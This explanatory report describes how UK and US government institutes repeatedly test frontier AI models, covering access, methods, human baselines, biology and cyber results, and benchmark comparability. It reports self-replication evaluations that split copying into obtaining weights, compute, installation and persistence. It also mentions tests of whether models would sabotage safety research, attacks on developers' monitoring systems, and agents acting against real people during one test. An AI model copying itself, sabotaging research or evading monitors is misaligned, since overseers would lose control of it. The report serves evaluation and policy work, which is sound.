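# Tracking the capability frontier of AI models through repeated government evaluations

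## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what repeated testing adds

Since late 2023, a few governments have themselves tested the most capable AI models as new ones have arrived. The two main bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre, usually called CAISI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both measure what the best models can do in areas such as computer security and biology. Testing successive models also lets them track how fast those abilities are growing.

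A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so which models qualify changes over time. Nearly all are large language models, which read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Testers measure how much work a model does by counting tokens. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and a model that carries out a multi-step task this way is an agent. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and offers the model only as a service, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them privately and try to remove the developer's protections.

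An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a type of evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so evaluators can give many models the same test. The methods in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* include automatically scored question sets, simulated computer networks that an agent must navigate, and studies of how much a model helps human volunteers.

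### The British and American institutes

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. He announced the institute that November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. When the institute's first chair arrived in June 2023, the UK science department had a single AI researcher, as the chair recounted in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By May 2024 there were more than 30 technical staff.

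The institute is a directorate of that department. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. The abbreviation AISI was already established by then, and it fits both names. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), linked the name change to a more focused remit and said the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025.

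In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on testing models likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general ability. This is a sensible way to follow the frontier, but it makes the institute's trends a poor guide to the average model in use. The institute also argued that a state body can use national security information in its tests, which few outside evaluators could do.

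The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's home page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. This name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), and it probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026 on "Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page since updated, cites the same order as the reason NASA changed its own wording. Most of the centre's published evaluations carry the name CAISI, so that name remains the convenient one.

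Like AISI, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks to national security, especially in computer security, biology and chemical weapons. But NIST also charges it with assessing the AI systems of "adversary" countries, the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and with representing US interests against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome. These duties help explain why so many of its public assessments cover Chinese open-weight models, and why its work focuses so much on the gap between those and the leading American models.

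### How testers get access

Testers can download an open-weight model after release and run it on their own machines without anyone's permission. For a closed-weight model, the developer decides who may use it before launch and on what terms.

Governments depend on developers' goodwill for access to these models. At Bletchley Park, 11 countries and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed to work together on safety evaluations. The UK government later signed memoranda committing Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere to work with AISI, which also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and, since 5 May 2026, Microsoft. The EA Crux Project's online reference entry *US AI Safety Institute* dates the first formal US agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. The UK and US governments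 had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them.

Developers vary in what they give government testers. At a minimum, testers can use the model before its public release, often as a checkpoint, a saved version that may differ from the one released. In November 2025, for instance, AISI reported on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind also includes shared data, and in 2026 AISI attacked the internal monitoring systems that developers use to watch their own models.

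Testing before release gives the developer time to act on what the testers find. Beaumont wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways around the models' protections. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was among a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Testing after release comes too late for developers to fix problems before release, but testers can examine the version that people really use, and others can repeat the work. Either kind of testing can be used to track a trend, provided the testers record which version they had. However, a public service that refuses dangerous requests can hide some of the underlying model's capabilities.

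In autumn 2026, the arrangement came under strain. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The stated aim, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

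The administration later dropped the request, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried news first published by the Telegraph on 11 October. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that AISI cannot take early access for granted, because it has no legal power to compel a company to share anything. A House of Commons committee has called for a statutory right of access.

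Without access before release, AISI could still have tested the same models once they were on sale, and a delay of a few weeks barely changes a measured trend that spans three years. But the government would have lost its advance warning, learning of a new ability at the same time as everyone else.

### Other governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They have run joint testing exercises, and in July 2026 they completed a first guide to good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide and essays by three members. Singapore's institute wrote about testing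 whole systems instead of bare models, Canada's about what evaluators should disclose, and France's about what to do first when money and time are short. This work should make results from different countries easier to compare. So far, though, the public results that can be put in date order come essentially from the UK and the US.

### What repetition adds

A single score is hard to interpret. If a model solves half the tasks in a set, the tasks may be easy or the model may be good. Testing a series of models on the same tasks shows how performance changes, and the difficulty of the tasks matters much less because it is the same for every model. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models' success rate on software tasks that take a human expert an hour or more rose from below 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

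Enough repeated tests can show how fast capabilities are changing, which a single test cannot, however thorough. In December 2025, AISI estimated that the length of computer security tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026, it reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

Repeated testing also measures how far one group of models trails another. If a leading closed model reaches a certain score in January and the first open-weight model reaches it in June, the open-weight group is five months behind on that test. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two recent open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on computer security, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer can monitor its own service and block some users, but it cannot do this with weights that anyone can download.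 When a closed model shows a worrying skill, the lag therefore gives a rough estimate of how long defenders have before the skill is available without those controls.

This warning time may be the most valuable result of repeated testing. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that she worried about how fast the technology moves relative to the governments that must respond. With a growth rate, officials can estimate how long they have to prepare. In a hypothetical example, models that can handle one-hour tasks are three doublings away from handling eight-hour tasks. An official concerned about that point has two years if each doubling takes eight months, but one year if each takes four. An error in the estimated rate would therefore lead the official to misjudge the time left to prepare.

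It also assumes that the past rate will hold, which isn't guaranteed. The AI Security Institute warned readers not to treat its trends as a forecast and said that its tests leave out much of what determines a model's effect in the world.

### When results appear

The dates below come mainly from *Updates on AISI's work*, the AI Security Institute's index of its posts, and from NIST's news list. Some posts have no date, so their month is inferred from the posts listed around them.

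- **November 2023:** The UK announces AISI.
- **February 2024:** AISI explains its approach and reports that testing before release has begun.
- **20 May 2024:** AISI publishes its first technical results, from tests of publicly available models in April.
- **19 November 2024:** AISI and the US institute report jointly on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested before release.
- **18 December 2024:** The two do the same for OpenAI's o1.
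- **Second half of 2025:** CAISI evaluates several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- **18 December 2025:** AISI issues its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering two years of tests.
- **April to May 2026:** AISI reports on the computer security skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then updates its estimate of the doubling time. CAISI evaluates DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- **June to July 2026:** CAISI assesses GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. AISI measures the lag of open-weight models, and the two institutes jointly assess another, Kimi K3.
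- **August 2026:** AISI discloses that agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, releases GLM-5.3, on which CAISI then publishes.
- **28 September 2026:** AISI reports on the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks.
- **23 to 26 October 2026:** AISI publishes its analysis of the August incident and a test of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools.
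- **30 November 2026:** The prime minister's office publishes a letter to Andy Burnham from the AI Security Institute (2026).

Neither government publishes its evaluations quarterly. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet came six months after AISI's first technical results, and the next joint report followed within 30 days. Many assessments appear around the date a developer releases an important model, or some weeks later. Broader studies of trends come out when they are ready, and as of late October 2026 AISI's index listed no second edition of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

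Events inside the institutes also interrupt testing. AISI paused its riskiest computer security tests after the incident it disclosed in August, and it could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A month with few entries in the list is therefore not evidence that little happened in AI.

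Following releases is a reasonable way to track the frontier, since the best publicly available model changes only when somebody releases a better one. However, outsiders see only some of the results. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 but had published separate reports on only a few of them, and it designed the *Frontier AI Trends Report* to show the general direction without comparing particular models or developers. Outsiders can check the direction of the British trend against other evidence, but they cannot rebuild it model by model.

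## Choosing what to measure and comparing models with human experts

Governments test whether a model can do some of the things a disaster would require, because they cannot test directly whether it will cause one. Testers start from a risk model, an account of who might cause the harm, what those people would have to do and where they would get stuck without help. For example, untrained people who want to produce a dangerous biological agent would need specialist knowledge, a workable plan, practical laboratory skill and a way to find out why an experiment failed. Testers can write tasks for all of these. The same people would also need materials, a place to work and a motive, but testing a model reveals little about those.

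In practice, the risk model and the tasks develop together. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how results from AISI's first question sets led to more detailed risk models, which led the institute to regroup its questions and add new ones. For each question, they ask what it would mean for the risk if a model consistently answered correctly, and who would be asking. A layperson's question might contain a common misconception, while a specialist's might combine two fields. They often saw writers produce exam-style questions that were nothing like what a real user would type.

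The same method works for harms a model could cause on its own, such as copying itself beyond its developer's control. AISI split this into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. It then wrote small tasks for each part, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider.

### What each kind of test can show

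Question sets are the quickest kind of test. AISI mostly uses open-ended questions, because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the wrong options. Answers are between 100 and 400 words long. Experts write guidance on what counts as correct, partly correct or wrong, and a second language model, the autograder, applies it. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar developer, experts typically mark 50 of its answers on each set to check that the autograder's marks still match theirs. In an early statement of its methods, the AI Safety Institute called these sets broad but shallow, and useful for deciding where to investigate further.

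Knowing facts is different from being able to guide somebody through a long piece of work. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes tests in which the model must write a complete plan for a laboratory procedure. A good plan is more than 3,000 tokens long, compared with about 300 for an ordinary answer, and would take a human expert several hours to write. The autograder scores each plan from 0 to 10. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something essential and would fail if anyone followed it. AISI calls plans that score 5 or higher feasible.

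Marking is the weak point of this format. In one published example, on genetically modifying petunias, the autograder judged 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview to be feasible. Human experts then checked a small sample of passing plans from the models tested and lowered the marks of more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the autograder had been less strict than the experts about a requirement to name one component exactly. A lower mark doesn't always mean a failed plan, but the share of plans judged feasible can evidently depend heavily on how a grader reads one line of the guidance.

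In agent tasks, a program can often check the result, such as whether the model has found text hidden on a protected machine. This removes most arguments about marking. However, testers have to build the environment, and it is usually simpler and more forgiving than a real one.

The fourth format, the uplift study, measures people's performance. One group works with an AI model and the internet, a comparison group has only the internet, and the difference in their results is the uplift. Pencharz and colleagues consider this the gold standard because it comes closest to answering the question officials are asking. But an uplift study can take months, which is too long to repeat for every new model. Most of the trends therefore come from the other three formats, with an occasional uplift study to check whether those results carry over to real users.

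### Human baselines

AISI's chemistry and biology question sets each contain more than 280 open-ended questions on designing experiments, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Experts with PhDs or equivalent professional experience averaged 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. Readers need these human baselines to interpret a model's score. A model that scores 50%, for example, has beaten the expert average in both subjects, but without the baselines its score might look poor.

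A human baseline depends on who takes the test and under what conditions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that experts with plenty of time and web access show roughly the upper limit of human ability, while novices with little time are closer to an ordinary user without AI. A model could beat the novices and still fall well short of the experts. AISI therefore found it helpful to agree on the details of the baseline with the officials who would use the results, so that everyone knew whether a model beating it would be a cause for concern.

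Studies that compare models with experts can test those experts under quite different conditions. In AISI's tests of May 2024, the experts had web search and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared models and novices with experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and help from colleagues. A lead over experts in one of these studies therefore can't be compared with a lead in the other.

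The way people are paid can affect the human baseline. When AISI paid a base rate for each answer plus a bonus for each correct one, some people who met a hard question typed a short wrong answer and moved on. That lowers the baseline and makes the models look better than they are. AISI now prefers to work with people it has known for some time. Before a large study, it also asks colleagues how they would earn the money without doing the work.

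Testers also need enough people to detect a difference of a given size, and they can calculate that number in advance. In a small group, one or two unusually good or bad performers can skew the average and every comparison that uses it. The autograder must also treat human and machine answers alike. AISI checks this by comparing the share of answers that human graders and the autograder mark as correct.

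For software and computer security, the baseline is usually the time a skilled person would need for each task. AISI asked experts to estimate these times, which is much cheaper than timing people at work but less reliable. A task estimated at one hour might take 30 minutes or three hours.

### What "60% above experts" means

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports many of its biology and chemistry results relative to expert scores. In December 2025, it put the best models up to 60% above the expert baseline on biology questions. This figure is the model's score divided by the experts' score, minus one. Experts scored 38%, so the best model scored about 61%. In 2022, the leading models were 40% below the experts, which means a score of about 23%.

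The same score would be a smaller lead against a higher baseline. On the chemistry set, where experts averaged 48%, a score of 61% would be only 27% above them. The baseline also limits how large the lead can get. A perfect score would be 163% above experts in biology but 108% above them in chemistry, so the two curves aren't directly comparable even though they share an axis. An error in the baseline also changes the lead. If a larger group of biologists had averaged 42% instead of 38%, the same model's lead would have been 45% instead of 60%.

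Relative scores are still useful. They put tests of different difficulty on a scale that a minister can understand, and the date at which models pass the experts is easier to explain than a rise from 35% to 40%. But anyone using them should ask for the absolute scores too. Because a relative score compares the model's average with the experts' average, it also doesn't show what share of the experts the model beat. Zhang and colleagues cite a virology test that did measure this share, and a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

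### Biology and chemistry

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, so its figures describe AI capabilities as of 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones it covers.

According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the best model overtook biology experts on the question sets in the first quarter of 2024 and chemistry experts in the third. Results were similar on troubleshooting questions, where the task is to give advice on an experiment that has gone wrong. The first model outscored the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did so. The best scored a little over 80%, almost 90% higher than the biology experts' 44%. That score is high in both relative and absolute terms, unlike the 61% on general biology questions.

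Models took longer to pass experts on questions with photographs. These questions imitate what a novice might ask in a laboratory, such as what an instrument reading means. Until mid-2025, the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. In the second quarter of 2025, a model passed the experts for the first time, on two of the three types of task.

Models began writing feasible laboratory plans in late 2024. AISI tested some of these plans in a real laboratory to check that the scores given to them were reasonable. But in the computer-based part of biological design, agents could find the right data but often failed to complete a design. An average score for the whole field would have hidden this difference.

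AISI also ran an uplift study on plan writing. People without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* made the common mistake of reporting this as "almost five times more likely". Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 would give about 34 successes in 100, or 3.4 times as many. If 40 in 100 succeeded without AI, the same odds ratio would give about 76, less than twice as many. AISI didn't publish the two groups' success rates with the ratio,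 so readers can't tell how many more people succeeded.

By autumn 2026, testers had moved on to longer or less familiar tasks. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test built with SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, partly to prevent misuse. This protection weakens if a general-purpose agent can rebuild the tool from the published material. The test measures an agent's ability to build such tools much more than its knowledge of biology.

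*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a US chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed under a research agreement with NIST's CAISI. Government specialists advised on its scope and question types. It tests whether a model helps when the same chemical knowledge could serve legitimate research or an attack, and whether the model recognises the danger. Its results therefore reflect judgement and safeguards as well as knowledge, and they don't continue AISI's chemistry curve.

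Developers are making similar changes. The 100 tasks in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* require agents to interpret raw laboratory data, including the ambiguous results that published papers tend to leave out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asked GPT-6.2 to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had carried out but not yet made public. Because these tests have no earlier results, several more models must be tested before any of them can show a trend.

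### Software tasks and self-replication

The success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to 42% by mid-2025. These tasks are clearly specified, automatically checked pieces of engineering that an agent must complete without help. The clear specification makes them easier by removing a step that ordinary programming jobs often include, which is finding out what the customer wants.

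The self-replication results come from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself. AISI tracked 11 of them over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

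A 60% average can make a model seem closer to self-replication than it is, because in the real world the model would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone stopping it. As an illustration, a model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would pass all four about 13% of the time. The real stages vary in difficulty, though, and a model might be able to retry. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real actions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to.

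Both sets of figures are now well over a year old, and they probably understate the ability of current models by a wide margin. AISI's estimates for computer security also suggest this, since task lengths there grew faster in 2026 than before. AISI's published work also now focuses more on how models behave. In April 2026, for example, it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research if they had the opportunity. A programme tracking the risk of losing control of AI has to assess both whether models are able to do this and whether they would.

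### Difficulty levels in computer security

AISI sorts its computer security tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. It plots a separate curve for each level, so slow progress on the hard tasks is visible even when models do well on the easy ones.

| Level | Human experience required | Best models' results up to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little or no security knowledge | Average success above 20% from late 2022 |
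| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | Under 9% in late 2023, above 20% from late 2024, 50% in the third quarter of 2025 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years, or deep knowledge of one speciality | AISI published a curve but no headline figure |
| Expert | At least 10 years | First task completed in the second quarter of 2025 |

The definitions come from AISI's glossary. A summary box in the same report instead gives the apprentice level as less than one year of experience. The discrepancy doesn't affect the trend, since the tasks stayed the same, but it matters to anyone describing the models' ability in human terms.

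The labels describe tasks, not models. A model that completes half of the apprentice tasks is not equivalent to an apprentice, who would also have to learn an employer's systems and decide what was worth working on. Completing one expert task is even weaker evidence that a model matches an expert, and shows only that models have begun to succeed at the hardest level.

AISI's own results show how much the setting matters. The report gave results for the first three stages of one cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to work its way through. AISI rated the first stage as suitable for a technical non-expert and the next two as apprentice level. Success rates on those two remained low, even though the best models completed half of the apprentice tasks in the main set. This may be because a network contains many more false leads than a self-contained exercise.

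Models have since improved at long tasks as well. In spring 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. The December 2025 figures are useful mainly as a starting point for 2026.

### From test scores to real-world harm

The main objection to these evaluations is that a good score on a task doesn't show that a model could help to cause real harm. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that readers should treat safety evaluations like any other experiments, asking what the testers measured and which claims the results support. A model's answers to a set of questions show that it could help with a biological attack only if we assume that a user could obtain those answers, recognise the wrong ones and carry out the rest in a laboratory.

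AISI's laboratory checks showed that some of the written plans that looked feasible do work. This supports the marking of the plans, but it doesn't show that a beginner could follow them. AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. However, the Trends Report gives neither success rates nor a comparison group for these studies. The link with heavier use also doesn't prove that the model was responsible, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

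Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much more detailed test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus, using low-risk materials. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

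The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Biology experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, although even this could plausibly have been due to chance.

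The trial could have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis chosen after the results were in, Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. For novices using the models of mid-2025, a modest benefit therefore seems most likely, and a very large one seems unlikely.

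Zhang and colleagues studied novices using many of the same models but gave them only computer-based tasks. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that people were not getting the best out of them. The participants and tasks differed from those in Active Site's trial, so the two results don't measure exactly how much gains on computer-based tasks differ from gains in the laboratory. They do show that a large gain in one need not bring a similar gain in the other.

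Interpreting a trend in test scores depends on understanding why the gain was so much smaller in the laboratory. One explanation is that laboratory work requires practical skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching it. If skill is the main barrier, models that score higher on written questions will do little to make novices more dangerous.

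The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In the trial, they often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and concluded that incorrect advice was common, so lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. To the extent that wrong answers held participants back, better scores on troubleshooting and planning do point to more help in the laboratory, and the 2025 trial would understate what a novice could do today with a model's help.

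Both explanations are probably partly true, and this affects what testers can conclude from a score. When a model does badly on questions that any serious attempt would involve, testers have some reason for reassurance, provided they tried hard to get its best performance. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the danger is real. By late 2025 the leading models had passed AISI's expert baselines in most of its biology and chemistry tests, so testers could no longer use those tests to rule much out, and studies with people became more important.

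Such studies are slow, however. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested only novices, although people with training might gain more from the same advice. Active Site said in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it was committed to repeating the work as models change. A second trial on the same tasks would directly measure, for the first time, whether the help novices get in a laboratory is growing along with the scores.

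## Keeping results comparable from one model to the next

A repeated test measures progress in AI only if the test stays the same. A score depends on many things besides the model, including the tasks and tools, which testers improve over time. When they do, part of the rise in scores comes from better testing.

### What to keep fixed and what to record

Testers can compare two scores taken a year apart only if they kept each of the following the same, or at least know how it changed.

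| Part of the test | What to keep or write down | How a change can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The exact list, and the version of each task | Easier or repaired tasks look like a better model |
| Scaffold | Tools, instructions and code version | Better tools look like a better model |
| Token budget | The limit per attempt, and which tokens count | A higher limit lets slow attempts finish |
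| Attempts | The number per task, and how they combine into a score | The best of several attempts beats their average |
| Grading | The marking guidance, and the grader's version | A more lenient grader raises every score |
| Checkpoint | The saved version, who hosted it and which safeguards were on | Two versions can share one name |
| Date | When the developer released that version, and when testers ran it | A correct score lands at the wrong point on the time axis |

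Evaluators are still settling on common practices. When CAISI published draft guidance in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked readers which of the practices were established and which were only emerging.

Changes to a benchmark can shift scores by as much as the gaps between rival models. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, and found faults in 28. After they fixed the faults, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents. The ranking hardly changed, so the faulty version was still a fair guide to which agent was best. But comparing an old agent's score on the faulty version with a new agent's score on the repaired one would have exaggerated progress. Tasks can also change without anyone editing them, because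 they often rely on outside software that changes.

Scaffolds matter about as much. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. It also found that some companies hosting open-weight models returned errors or cut answers short, and that hosts served a recently released model noticeably worse than an established one. This makes the newest models look weaker and makes progress over time look slower than it is. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources.

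A score depends on how many attempts a model gets and how they are counted. Suppose a model succeeds in half its attempts at a task. In three attempts, it will succeed at least once 88% of the time and all three times only 13% of the time. The higher figure matters to an attacker who can retry freely, while the lower one matters more to an ordinary user, since an agent should solve a task without repeated requests, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) puts it. AISI's trend charts use the average success rate, which here is 50%.

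Testers must also decide whether an agent may submit another answer within the same attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, found that resubmission raised scores by 6 to 17 points on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the gain was 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not.

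Grading should never vary between models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lets testers adapt instructions and settings to a model when they want to know the best it can do, but tells them to mark all answers with the same criteria and graders. That becomes difficult if the grader is a language model that its developer later withdraws. If testers have kept full records, as the network advises, a replacement grader can mark the old answers as well as the new ones.

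Evaluators also need to check a replacement grader against people, who may disagree with each other. In *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents in commercial use, the autograder agreed with a lenient expert on 89.7% of 1,000 judgements and with a strict one on 85%. A consistently lenient grader distorts a trend only a little, but changing graders partway through can make scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the models.

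### A fixed setup or a best effort

To measure how fast models are improving, testers should give every model the same tools and token budget. This makes results comparable but understates what newer models can do, since they may be able to use tools and time that the fixed setup doesn't offer. Testers who want to know how dangerous a particular model could be should adapt everything to that model, as a determined attacker would. This gets closer to the most the model can do, but differences between models' scores will then partly reflect differences in how they were tested.

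The AI Security Institute measured how much the scaffold affected one leading model's results. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for computer security tasks. They changed the agent's command-line tool, added known attack patterns to its instructions and reorganised the agent to handle longer tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The model also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed with an unoptimised scaffold.

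The ten-point gain from two weeks of scaffold engineering roughly matched five months of progress in models. Between late 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose by about 2 points a month. The comparison is loose because the scaffold experiment used a different mix of tasks. The institute's account is slightly unclear about where it measured the gain. The main text gives the "development set", but according to the chart's caption, staff developed the scaffold on a separate set. If they measured the gain on the tasks they had used for tuning, the true gain is probably smaller.

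A fixed token budget isn't enough to keep a setup constant, because the better scaffold had the same effect at the 25% success level as multiplying the budget by almost eight.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its regular measurements on narrow cyber tasks comparable. AISI accepts that this understates what models can do. The limit also affects estimates of time horizons and their growth. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges.

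As models get better at long tasks, a fixed token limit hides more of their ability. AISI and Irregular, a security company, gave older and newer models much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and that newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Older models had often got stuck early, so stopping them at 2.5 million tokens lowered their scores only slightly. A fixed limit also cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer need more tokens, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* found.

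Token limits lower scores on some tests but hardly affect others. McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, with one simple scaffold and five attempts at each task under each condition. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added nearly 12 points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. Testers therefore need to check how a limit affects each test before deciding that it is harmless.

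McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same token budgets across a wide range. Testers can do this with one set of long attempts per model, because each attempt also contains the result of every shorter one. They note how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, and the score at any limit is the share of attempts that succeeded within it. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens therefore also provides a result at 2.5 million, which testers can compare with their old data. This works as long as the agent doesn't approach the task differently when it has a higher limit.

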